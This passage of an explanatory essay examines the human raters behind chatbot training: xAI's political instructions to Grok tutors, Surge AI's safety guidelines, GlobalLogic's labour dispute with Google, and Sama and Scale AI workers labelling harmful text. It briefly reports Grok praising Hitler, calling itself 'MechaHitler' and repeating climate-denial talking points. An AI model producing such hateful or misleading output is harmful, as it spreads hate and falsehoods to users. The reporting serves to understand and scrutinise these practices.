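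Basic repeat testing is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would identify raters who answer almost at random, but testing whether wording affects a rater's answers requires additional, reworded items.

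Even a rater who passes all these tests may be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To detect this, researchers would have to interview raters about how they understood the word, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

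## xAI's tutors and political instructions to raters

A developer can stop raters from applying their own standards by giving them detailed instructions on which answers are good. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this for contested political questions when it trained its chatbot, Grok. It calls its raters tutors and employs them directly, while its competitors mostly use contractors from outside firms.

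Most of what outsiders know about the instructions comes from Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025. The outlet reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisals. xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

### What xAI told its tutors

Business Insider quoted from an xAI training document on bias and a general onboarding document, and described examples from an image project. Five workers said that new tutors had to review the bias document, which was still in use in early 2025. In that document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It defined wokeness as attention to important social issues, especially racial and social justice, but called it "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was to avoid topics such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism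 unless a user raised them.

The document listed ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Some, such as respecting human life and being witty at appropriate moments, would suit almost any chatbot.

Principles this broad leave a tutor plenty of room, so xAI added worked examples. It rated each one either "a shining example of what Grok should be" or "a violation of our principles":

| Question to Grok | Grok's answer | xAI's verdict |
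|---|---|---|
| What is the US government doing about the border crisis? | Listed five kinds of government measure and called the government committed to a humane approach | Violation: it left out the government's critics |
| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes, but racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently | Violation: the answer should have remained "a hard yes" |
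| What is your opinion of Disney's diversity quota? | Claimed to have no opinion, but said the quota could help create "meaningful representation" | Violation: it gave an opinion after all, and ignored the company's workforce |
| How do you define a black person, and what do you think of the "one-drop rule"? | Gave a definition and history, and criticised the rule for perpetuating racial division | Shining example: thorough and factually sound |

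xAI's idea of neutrality differs between the first two examples. On the border, Grok should have given different viewpoints equal value. On racism, it should have given a plain yes, although xAI also faulted the answer for not considering alternative perspectives. The onboarding document told tutors to reject answers claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". A tutor therefore has to know which questions have two sides, and mostly learns this from the examples. This is where the employer's values enter the ratings.

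The examples don't all lean to the right. The highly rated answer on the one-drop rule condemns racial segregation. When asked whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to say that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of harm is very different.

In late 2024, xAI also started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors wrote challenging questions about subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then improved Grok's answers. They had to watch for political correctness, including unprompted use of terms like LGBTQ+. They also had to encourage openness to ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. DeepMind, by contrast, had given Sparrow's raters a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories.

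The image project, Aurora, is weaker evidence of political instruction. Tutors saw eight generated images for each prompt and picked the two or more that matched it best. Four of the ten examples they received were openly political, including one of the financier George Soros in hell. But xAI told them the images came from users' requests on X, Musk's social network. Tutors also did not have to endorse a prompt to choose the images that matched it best.

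Four workers felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One said they were training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and suspected that the tutors' training was meant to filter out people with left-leaning views. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". Both could be fair, since detailed guidelines are common even if these particular ones are not. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT could also have filtered out people for their opinions, because it compared candidates' judgements of political text with those of its researchers.

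### Whether tutors followed the instructions

The evidence that the instructions existed is strong, because Business Insider read the documents and workers confirmed that xAI used them. There is much less evidence that tutors followed them. Workers described their assignments, but Business Insider did not report a sample of finished ratings or any agreement figures.

Raters don't always follow written instructions. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with dead links even though the researchers had warned them about made-up URLs. An xAI tutor who thinks racism is often systemic might still mark the qualified answer as a violation to keep the job, or might quietly approve it.

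xAI could check by having new tutors rate the same answers before and after reading the document. If 50% called the qualified answer a violation beforehand and 90% did so afterwards, most of the verdicts would predate the instructions, which would account for the other 40 points. A figure of 90% among trained tutors alone would prove little, because xAI might have hired people who already agreed with it.

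The manual could also influence Grok without the tutors. CBS News explains that people or AI systems can use a developer's manual as a rubric for evaluating answers. It is not known whether xAI gave its manual to an AI grader.

### Whether the ratings changed Grok's answers

Tests from the time show no simple shift to the right. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* examined answers from Grok-2, an earlier version. Grok relied heavily on media sources, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that the researcher found its responses balanced on the whole. But questions about a German election are a weak test of how instructions about American arguments over race and gender affected Grok. Answers based on web sources may also depend more on those sources than on tutors' ratings.

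Conservative users later complained that Grok was still too liberal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem* quotes replies to them in which Grok wrote that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot has no memory of its training and may be repeating press coverage, so these replies aren't evidence of how xAI trained Grok.

Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that observers noticed a newer version of Grok promoting fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not. That would fit xAI's instruction to avoid climate "activism", but the change could also have come from different training text or standing instructions rather than from ratings. Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material, but CBS News could not establish whether xAI used it.

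The New York Times came closer to separating these causes by testing Grok's system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A system prompt changes a model's answers immediately, without further training. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used over time.

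With its May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July prompt to be "politically incorrect", it associated the left with more violent incidents. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

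The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these prompts. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the most useful evidence about the tutors' influence, because removing a system prompt leaves the effects of earlier training in place. If the tutors' ratings had pushed Grok far to the right, this version's answers should have leaned that way too. But the ratings might still have moved Grok towards the centre if it would otherwise have leaned left, as Musk complained. To find out, xAI would have to train the same model with and without the political ratings and compare the results without system prompts.

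### The failures that xAI blamed on prompts

In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. A statement on Grok's account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), attributed the failure to three instructions: not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Together, the statement said, these led Grok to repeat hateful views from earlier in a thread in order to be engaging.

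xAI said it had found the lines through experiments that included ablations, meaning tests in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes. Outsiders could not easily check this. xAI had begun publishing its system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change to one of them, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports. Yet Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the published history.

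A prompt works on what the model has already learned, so it can be the immediate cause of an output without being the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on both probably contributed. This doesn't show that the tutors' ratings contributed. The tutors' document and the July prompts are both hostile to political correctness, but possibly only because the same company wrote them.

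### From generalists to specialists

On 12 September 2025, xAI emailed its generalist tutors that it was reducing their number. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) cites a Business Insider report, based on internal messages, that the company laid off at least 500 people. Shortly before, Futurism had put the team at about 1,500 workers, paid $35 to $65 an hour, so xAI dismissed roughly a third of them. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* adds that xAI promised to pay the dismissed workers until their contracts ended on 30 November.

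When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post on X about its hiring plans, which included a tenfold increase in specialist tutors. This confirmed the company's change of direction, but the figure of 500 comes from Business Insider's reporting.

By March 2026, xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts to train Grok, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reports. It also laid off more staff that month. In June, it temporarily stopped hiring specialist tutors, partly because its personnel department could not keep up, according to people quoted in Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. Hundreds of tutors remained, which suggests that the promised expansion had not replaced all the people who left.

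The reporting does not link the layoffs to the political instructions, but generalists are the most likely to rate everyday political questions. It is unclear who does this work now or whether xAI still uses the same document.

### Surge AI's safety rules

Surge AI, a data vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI, also gave raters detailed instructions on sensitive subjects. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), an 83-page guidelines document, last updated in July 2024, was open to anyone with the link until a reporter contacted the company. Surge told raters which requests a chatbot should refuse, whereas xAI mainly described what a good political answer should look like.

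Small differences in wording often decided whether a chatbot should answer. Under Surge's rules, it should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. The rules always forbade medical advice. Raters were to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour, told Inc. that this last rule reflects a "techno-solutionist" outlook.

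Surge told raters that most of its changes let chatbots do more than before. It said that raters who marked an answer as unsafe but personally thought it was fine might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". A rater's own opinion could therefore count as a reason to be more lenient. Inc. quotes no similar advice for raters who found an answer harmful although the rules allowed it.

A Surge spokesperson told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that it was updated only a year earlier and addressed its instructions to data workers. It is unclear which clients' models, if any, these rules influenced.

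A client may not know what its vendor tells raters. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a Surge spreadsheet that allowed raters to use Bloomberg and Harvard University as sources but barred The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement. Surge may have had legal reasons for the list, but the choice of permitted newspapers can still affect what a model learns about politics.

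### Who should decide what counts as bias

One argument for central instructions is that someone's values will shape the answers anyway. People differ widely on questions about racism, so without guidance the verdict depends on which rater receives the question. A common rule makes the ratings more consistent. It also gives critics specific wording to dispute and a company to hold responsible, which they don't have when hundreds of raters each apply a private standard. In Coyne's terms, raters who follow a common rule serve as an extension of the company's judgement.

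But the consistency can be misleading. Suppose 70% of tutors agree that the answer about racism should be a plain yes and 30% think the qualification belongs there. If all of them follow the guidelines, their ratings will match perfectly. The 30% will have helped train a model to give an answer they think is incomplete, and nobody who sees only the ratings will know that they objected. A developer could let raters record separately whether an answer follows the guidelines and whether they agree with the guidelines. The company would then know how many raters disagree with a rule, though those raters would still have to enforce it.

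The accountability argument also depends on publication. The public learned of xAI's political instructions through leaked documents, and of Surge's rules because the company left them online. OpenAI, by contrast, published guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023. On touchy subjects, the chatbot was to describe other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad" (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*). That is also a political choice, and xAI's tutors might have marked some of the resulting answers as equivocation, but users could read the rule and dispute it.

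## Google's raters at GlobalLogic

xAI employs its tutors itself. Google buys much of its rating work from outside firms, both for its Gemini chatbot and for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. One of these firms is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the conglomerate Hitachi. Much of the public evidence about the work there comes from raters and former raters, some of them active in a union that was in dispute with the company.

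### Grading and rewriting answers

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him. He joined GlobalLogic on 1 May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters". He graded and rewrote answers, and drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it later brought in staffing agencies to find more.

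Raters had to make Gemini's answers and the search summaries sound natural, and check that they were accurate and properly sourced, according to Gulf News' *Google mass layoff*. In June 2024, a former GlobalLogic worker with a doctorate told The Christian Science Monitor that the job was like grading a paper that a high-school student had plagiarised from the internet. At about that time, Google's AI was recommending that people glue cheese to pizza and eat one rock a day. Anyone can spot faults like these, but it takes someone who knows the subject to spot a wrong drug dose or a flawed proof.

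GlobalLogic has two main grades of rater. Fraizer reports that generalists started at $16 an hour, while super raters, who usually have a master's or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. An advanced degree shows that a rater can handle difficult material, but a historian with a doctorate may be no better than a generalist at checking a chemistry answer.

The union said GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters on Google's products in early 2025, and Fraizer put the number at about 1,400 that May. Google does not publish how many AI workers it uses through contractors, but Shannon Wait, an organiser with the union, estimates that it may use as many as 12,000 across seven to ten companies.

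### Prompts outside a rater's expertise

GlobalLogic's raters could at first skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that Google had withdrawn this option, citing internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Under the new guidance, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better at it.

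Google did not deny the change. A spokesperson said it would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood and could still comment on things like formatting. This is partly reasonable, since someone who can't check a proof can still see that half of it is missing. But people don't always judge accuracy separately from other qualities. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who disliked an answer for other reasons also marked it as less factually accurate, and a rater impressed by a clear layout could similarly overrate an answer's accuracy.

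Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems are working. If so, an individual bad rating matters little, but the measurement can be distorted when many raters miss the same kind of error. Suppose one version of Gemini gets 10% of specialist questions wrong and another gets 20% wrong, and raters without the relevant knowledge notice only a fifth of the errors. They will report error rates of 2% and 4%, a gap of two points instead of ten, which a slightly better style could easily outweigh.

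Google could solve part of this problem by using the raters' notes to ignore accuracy scores from people who said they didn't know the subject, but it did not say in its statement whether it does this. The word "directly" also allows for indirect effects. If Google uses the ratings to choose between two versions of a model, they affect what users get, even if no reward model trains on them. The statement also covers only ratings, while Levario's job included rewriting answers and drafting instructions for training.

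Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers accurately reflect the material it was given and are detailed enough to be useful. Such a test can catch a summary that misreports its source, but it can't replace an expert when the source is wrong or there is no source to compare with.

### Pay and the ban on discussing it

Google's raters were complaining about pay before the dispute at GlobalLogic. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report on workers at other contractors, Appen and Accenture, who reviewed answers by Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Some earned as little as $14 an hour.

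At GlobalLogic, the main grievance was unequal pay for the same job. Gulf News reports Levario as saying that the firm paid raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other companies received $18 to $22. These figures probably describe super raters, since generalists started at lower pay. Fraizer writes that subcontracted raters made about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the staffing agencies took their cut. The two accounts are consistent, but neither cites payroll records, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

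On 21 January 2025, Levario and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. About two weeks later, the company restricted the channels' use. Fraizer describes a ban on using them during working hours. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports the union's allegation that GlobalLogic banned talk of wages but still let employees discuss other subjects unrelated to work.

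The difference matters legally because a US employer may sometimes restrict all chat at work, but one that allows talk about films and pets generally has to allow talk about pay. A recording that the union shared with reporters supports the union's version. In it, a manager encourages staff to share jokes and memes, but says that talk about "what's fair, money and days off" isn't appropriate to share with everyone.

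Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning in February, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. He says the company told him he had broken the new policy. Union membership then tripled, according to Fraizer. Another super rater, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting with the company's consent and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too. It later fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

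Google has consistently said that the raters are "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. Google told Eidelson that it chooses suppliers carefully and audits them against its code of conduct.

### The layoffs of August 2025

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025, and in April its workers published a letter demanding equal pay and more job security. In August, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Goreja, relaying a WIRED report in the newspaper *Business Standard*, writes that more of them worked for GlobalLogic than for any other contracting company.

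Many workers allege that the layoffs were a response to their campaign over pay and conditions. Some also fear that they trained the systems that replaced them. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and also with Google needing fewer raters. The earlier layoffs also overlapped with the union campaign, so they don't show which explanation is right. A list of who was dismissed would be better evidence. If, for example, GlobalLogic had cut 15% of its raters overall but 40% of those who openly supported the union, chance would be an unlikely explanation, though the company could still argue that the two groups did different work.

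### How the complaints stand

The union took its case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects employees' right to act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a recognised union. Anyone can file a charge, which is only an allegation. The agency investigates it and, if it finds merit, can prosecute the employer before one of its own judges.

AWU filed its first charge on 18 February 2025, a few days after Levario's dismissal. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) lists alleged coercive rules and retaliation. The union filed a second charge on 7 March. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025) adds alleged surveillance, which would fit Bailey's account of the private chat, although the record names no worker. On 30 May the union amended both charges and filed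 a third, over a discharge, which the NLRB also lists as *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025).

The agency still listed the first charge as open in December 2025, the second in February 2026 and the third in April 2026. None of the three records shows a ruling or settlement, but the NLRB warns that its lists don't include every action, and the records don't show where the union's charges stood by late 2026. An individual filed another charge in Florida on 12 December 2025, again over rules and retaliation. The NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) lists that case as open but doesn't show whether the person was a rater.

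Some of the delay may be because President Trump dismissed a member of the NLRB's board in January 2025, which left too few members to decide cases. The board was issuing decisions again by April 2026. If the union wins, the NLRB can order GlobalLogic to change its rules and reinstate workers with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages.

The charges name GlobalLogic, Hitachi and Digitive as employers, but not Google. A separate case concerns whether Google shares responsibility for contractors like these. On 8 April 2026, the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of a group of writers and analysts at Accenture and ordered it to bargain with AWU. The NLRB declined to reopen questions about the workers' representation that it said the parties had argued, or could have argued, earlier. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, quotes Google's reply that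 it is not their employer and shouldn't be involved. Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) reports that Google and the union then asked different appeals courts to review the ruling. A final decision against Google would help GlobalLogic's raters argue that Google has to bargain with them too, but it would not settle the question, because Google may control their work to a different degree.

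### The union's survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* extends beyond GlobalLogic to people across the United States who train and test AI for contractors. It draws on a survey of 160 workers and 15 in-depth interviews. AWU-CWA, the union that filed the charges against GlobalLogic, carried out the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the two groups use the results to argue for workers' right to organise.

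Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $435. A rater with that wage and those hours who also waited eight hours without pay would earn $11.76 an hour overall.

The report groups unclear performance measures, time pressure and poor training together as signs that workers have little control over their work. Some employers give each task an average estimated time, or AET. More than half of the workers with these targets felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. This suggests that the complaint about unfamiliar subjects extends well beyond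 Gemini, though a worker may know a task's subject without having been trained for the task.

These figures are better evidence that such problems exist than of how common they are. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight points for a result near 50%, and the margin is wider for questions about AETs because only some respondents had them. Workers with grievances may also be more willing to answer a union's survey. But workers are well placed to answer the questions about waiting and pay, which concern their own hours and wages. It is harder for them to judge whether a task allows enough time for accurate work, because they may not know whether a check they had to skip would have changed their rating.

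AWU-CWA and TechEquity also argue that workers' lack of control makes AI systems riskier. That is plausible, but a survey of workers can't show it, because it doesn't compare the ratings they produced under different conditions.

### What targets could do to ratings

A time limit can match the average task and still be too short for the tasks that matter most. Suppose nine tasks take five minutes each and a tenth takes 25, for an average of seven. A rater who can carry over the time saved on easy tasks will finish all ten on schedule. If every task has its own seven-minute limit, the rater has only seven of the 25 minutes the hard one needs, and has to judge it by what is visible at a glance, such as length, tone and the presence of links. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters working to tight limits approved many wrong answers that looked polished in this way.

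Agreement targets can also reward raters for choosing the answer they think is worse. A rater might find an invented source in the longer of two answers and be 90% sure that the shorter one is better, but expect 80% of her colleagues to choose the longer one because they won't check the source. She should choose the shorter answer if her employer rewards correct judgements, but if it rewards agreement, the longer answer gives her an 80% chance of a match instead of 20%. Even a careful, hard-working rater can follow that incentive, and the developer will then see a higher agreement rate but lose the judgement that would have exposed the error.

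When a company scores raters against an official answer instead of against each other, they have to predict the company's judgement rather than their colleagues'. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators on Google's products to be 97% accurate, while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. He does not explain how the company calculates accuracy. If it measures agreement with official answers, and 5% of those are wrong, a moderator with perfect judgement would score 95% and miss the target unless she learned to reproduce the mistakes. A moderator who never flagged anything might still pass if harmful material were rare.

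A target of 97% would be far too high for the comparisons in OpenAI's early projects, where even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, but it could make sense for content with clear rules. The limit on questions is harder to defend, because raters who misread a guideline need some way to find out, such as the chat room that OpenAI provided. The limit does keep judgements independent, so that one confident moderator can't mislead the others.

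Employers need some check on raters, since people who click at random would otherwise keep their jobs and spoil the data. The evidence that targets distort ratings at GlobalLogic comes only from workers' accounts, and neither Google nor GlobalLogic appears to have published a test of this. Wen and colleagues never varied their raters' time limits, so their results don't show how much extra time would have helped. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study can't separate the effect of extra time from that of practice.

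Google could measure the effect by giving raters the same answers, some with planted errors. It could randomly assign the raters to work with or without a time limit, and to earn a bonus either for agreeing with other raters or for finding the errors. If the agreement bonus raised agreement but raters found fewer errors, Google would know that the extra agreement came from guessing what others would say.

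## Sama, Outlier and the rating of harmful text

GlobalLogic's raters could skip a task if its harmful material required a special consent form. Other firms hire people specifically to work with such material. A developer that wants its chatbot to recognise abuse, refuse to plan a murder or respond well to a suicidal user needs examples of each, and people have to read, sort or write many of them.

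### What people do with harmful text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI therefore built a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. People label sample passages, for example as sexual abuse or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its predictions match their labels. The classifier can then check new text without human labels. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them, and the labelling also helped the company remove toxic text from training data.

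A classifier for harmful text needs more than a few extreme examples. If it were trained only on graphic abuse and cooking recipes, it could tell them apart by vocabulary, and might then block a court report or a survivor's request for advice. Labellers therefore have to read borderline passages closely enough to classify each one.

Labelling harmful text differs from preference ranking because raters record what a passage contains, not which of two answers is better. Raters who compare answers can still encounter distressing material, for instance when they choose between two replies to someone in crisis. In red-teaming, raters write such material themselves, as Anthropic's raters did.

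### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. For the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed hundreds of pages of the companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

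About three dozen people in Kenya labelled passages for OpenAI's classifier, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Sama disputed several of Perrigo's findings:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
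| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could have only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

The evidence on pay is the strongest, because Perrigo saw payslips and Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, but Sama said this also had to cover premises, benefits, checkers and team leaders. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

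The workers' figures imply that a labeller had between 2.2 and 3.6 minutes per passage, while Sama's figure implies nearly eight. Reading alone takes about four minutes for a passage of 1,000 words. The workers also earned commission for speed and accuracy, and said that pressure to produce more left little time for counselling.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and told him, "That was torture." Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was among the three dozen workers.

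OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. If the workers' accounts are right, these protections did not work as OpenAI believed, and its reply does not show that it ever checked whether they did.

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned. It had begun a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and said OpenAI had sent additional instructions that included illegal categories. According to a billing document, the pilot's sample contained images that OpenAI's codes classed as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such images and did not open the files. The workers said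 their managers gave them another reason for the cancellation, which was TIME's investigation that month into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to harmful text but also cost them money. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that Sama wanted to protect them from dangerous material, the staff replied that they provided for their families with this work.

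### Organising and legal claims in Kenya

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work by March, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi on its Facebook contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* says Perrigo's Facebook investigation led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya, still under way at the time of writing, and to a successful vote by affected workers to unionize. These workers moderated social media posts, but their case could also matter to people who label text for AI developers, because it concerns a foreign client's duties to a contractor's employees.

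If a platform closes, a union has no employer to bargain with. Scale AI closed its platform Remotasks in Kenya in March 2024. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Scale said it had given three weeks' notice but later admitted that Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors".

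### Schuster v. Scale AI

Six contractors sued Scale and two of its subsidiaries, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem, in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025. Outlier is Scale's platform for freelance raters and has more than 900,000 of them, according to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*.

The plaintiffs describe a wider range of work than Sama's. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary on ClassAction.org, reports that they responded to prompts about suicide, murder and bomb-making and marked images as safe or unsafe. One woman says she had to find a picture for the category "Sex Related Crimes" and write prompts asking how to hurt the woman in it. Another says she answered questions from real people, including some who wanted to kill themselves. She therefore had to worry about how her answers might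 affect them, as well as about what she had read.

The contractors say the work gave them nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They accuse the companies of negligence and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* highlights two less familiar claims in the complaint. "Moral injury" is the harm people may suffer from acting against their deeply held values, and "institutional betrayal" is an employer's failure to prevent or respond properly to highly distressing conditions.

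A central allegation in the contractors' suit is that the companies did not accurately disclose what the work involved (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). The complaint also alleges that Scale promised counselling but never provided it, and that it removed people from projects or the platform when they complained. One of the contractors' lawyers told Inc. that requests for a therapist were met with "either sort of laughter or silence" (*Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*).

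Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that training models to prevent abusive content is critical to safe AI, and that Scale does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material. He also pointed out that a judge had dismissed an earlier suit by the same law firm against OpenAI and Microsoft, though that suit concerned training data, not working conditions. Scale says workers can opt out and have access to wellness programmes, according to Best of AI's *Scale AI is facing a third worker lawsuit in about a month*, a summary of TechCrunch's report.

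Both sides could be right about opting out. Outlier may let contractors decline a project, and those who decline may still get less work afterwards. Scale's records could help settle this if they show how many hours contractors received before and after refusing a task or complaining, compared with similar contractors who did neither.

The plaintiffs want damages, better safety procedures and a medical monitoring programme, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*. One of them, Steve McKinney, also leads a separate wage suit, which Scale and others have agreed to settle for $12.5 million, subject to final approval.

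An undated commentary by Epstein Becker Green describes the psychological harm case as pending. Neither that commentary nor the reports on the filing mention a ruling, so the claims remain allegations, and the case's status by late 2026 is unclear. A court might never rule on the claims. In a similar case described in Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*, a federal judge sent a former TikTok moderator to private arbitration because she had signed an agreement with the contractor that employed her.

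### Whether strain changes the ratings

Raters' distress might also affect the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay any advice. A model trained on these choices would comfort distressed users more and be slower to suggest that they get help.

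If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the share of all judgements that favour it becomes:

p + f × δ

Here p is the share without strain. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the comforting reply a reward advantage of about 0.12. With a β of 0.1, as in the earlier example of the blunt and gentle answers, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by 3.3, so a model that originally chose it half the time would choose it about 77% of the time.

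As with other errors that raters share, hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and agreement figures might not reveal it. Developers usually test a reward model on more judgements from the same pool of raters, so that test would miss it too.

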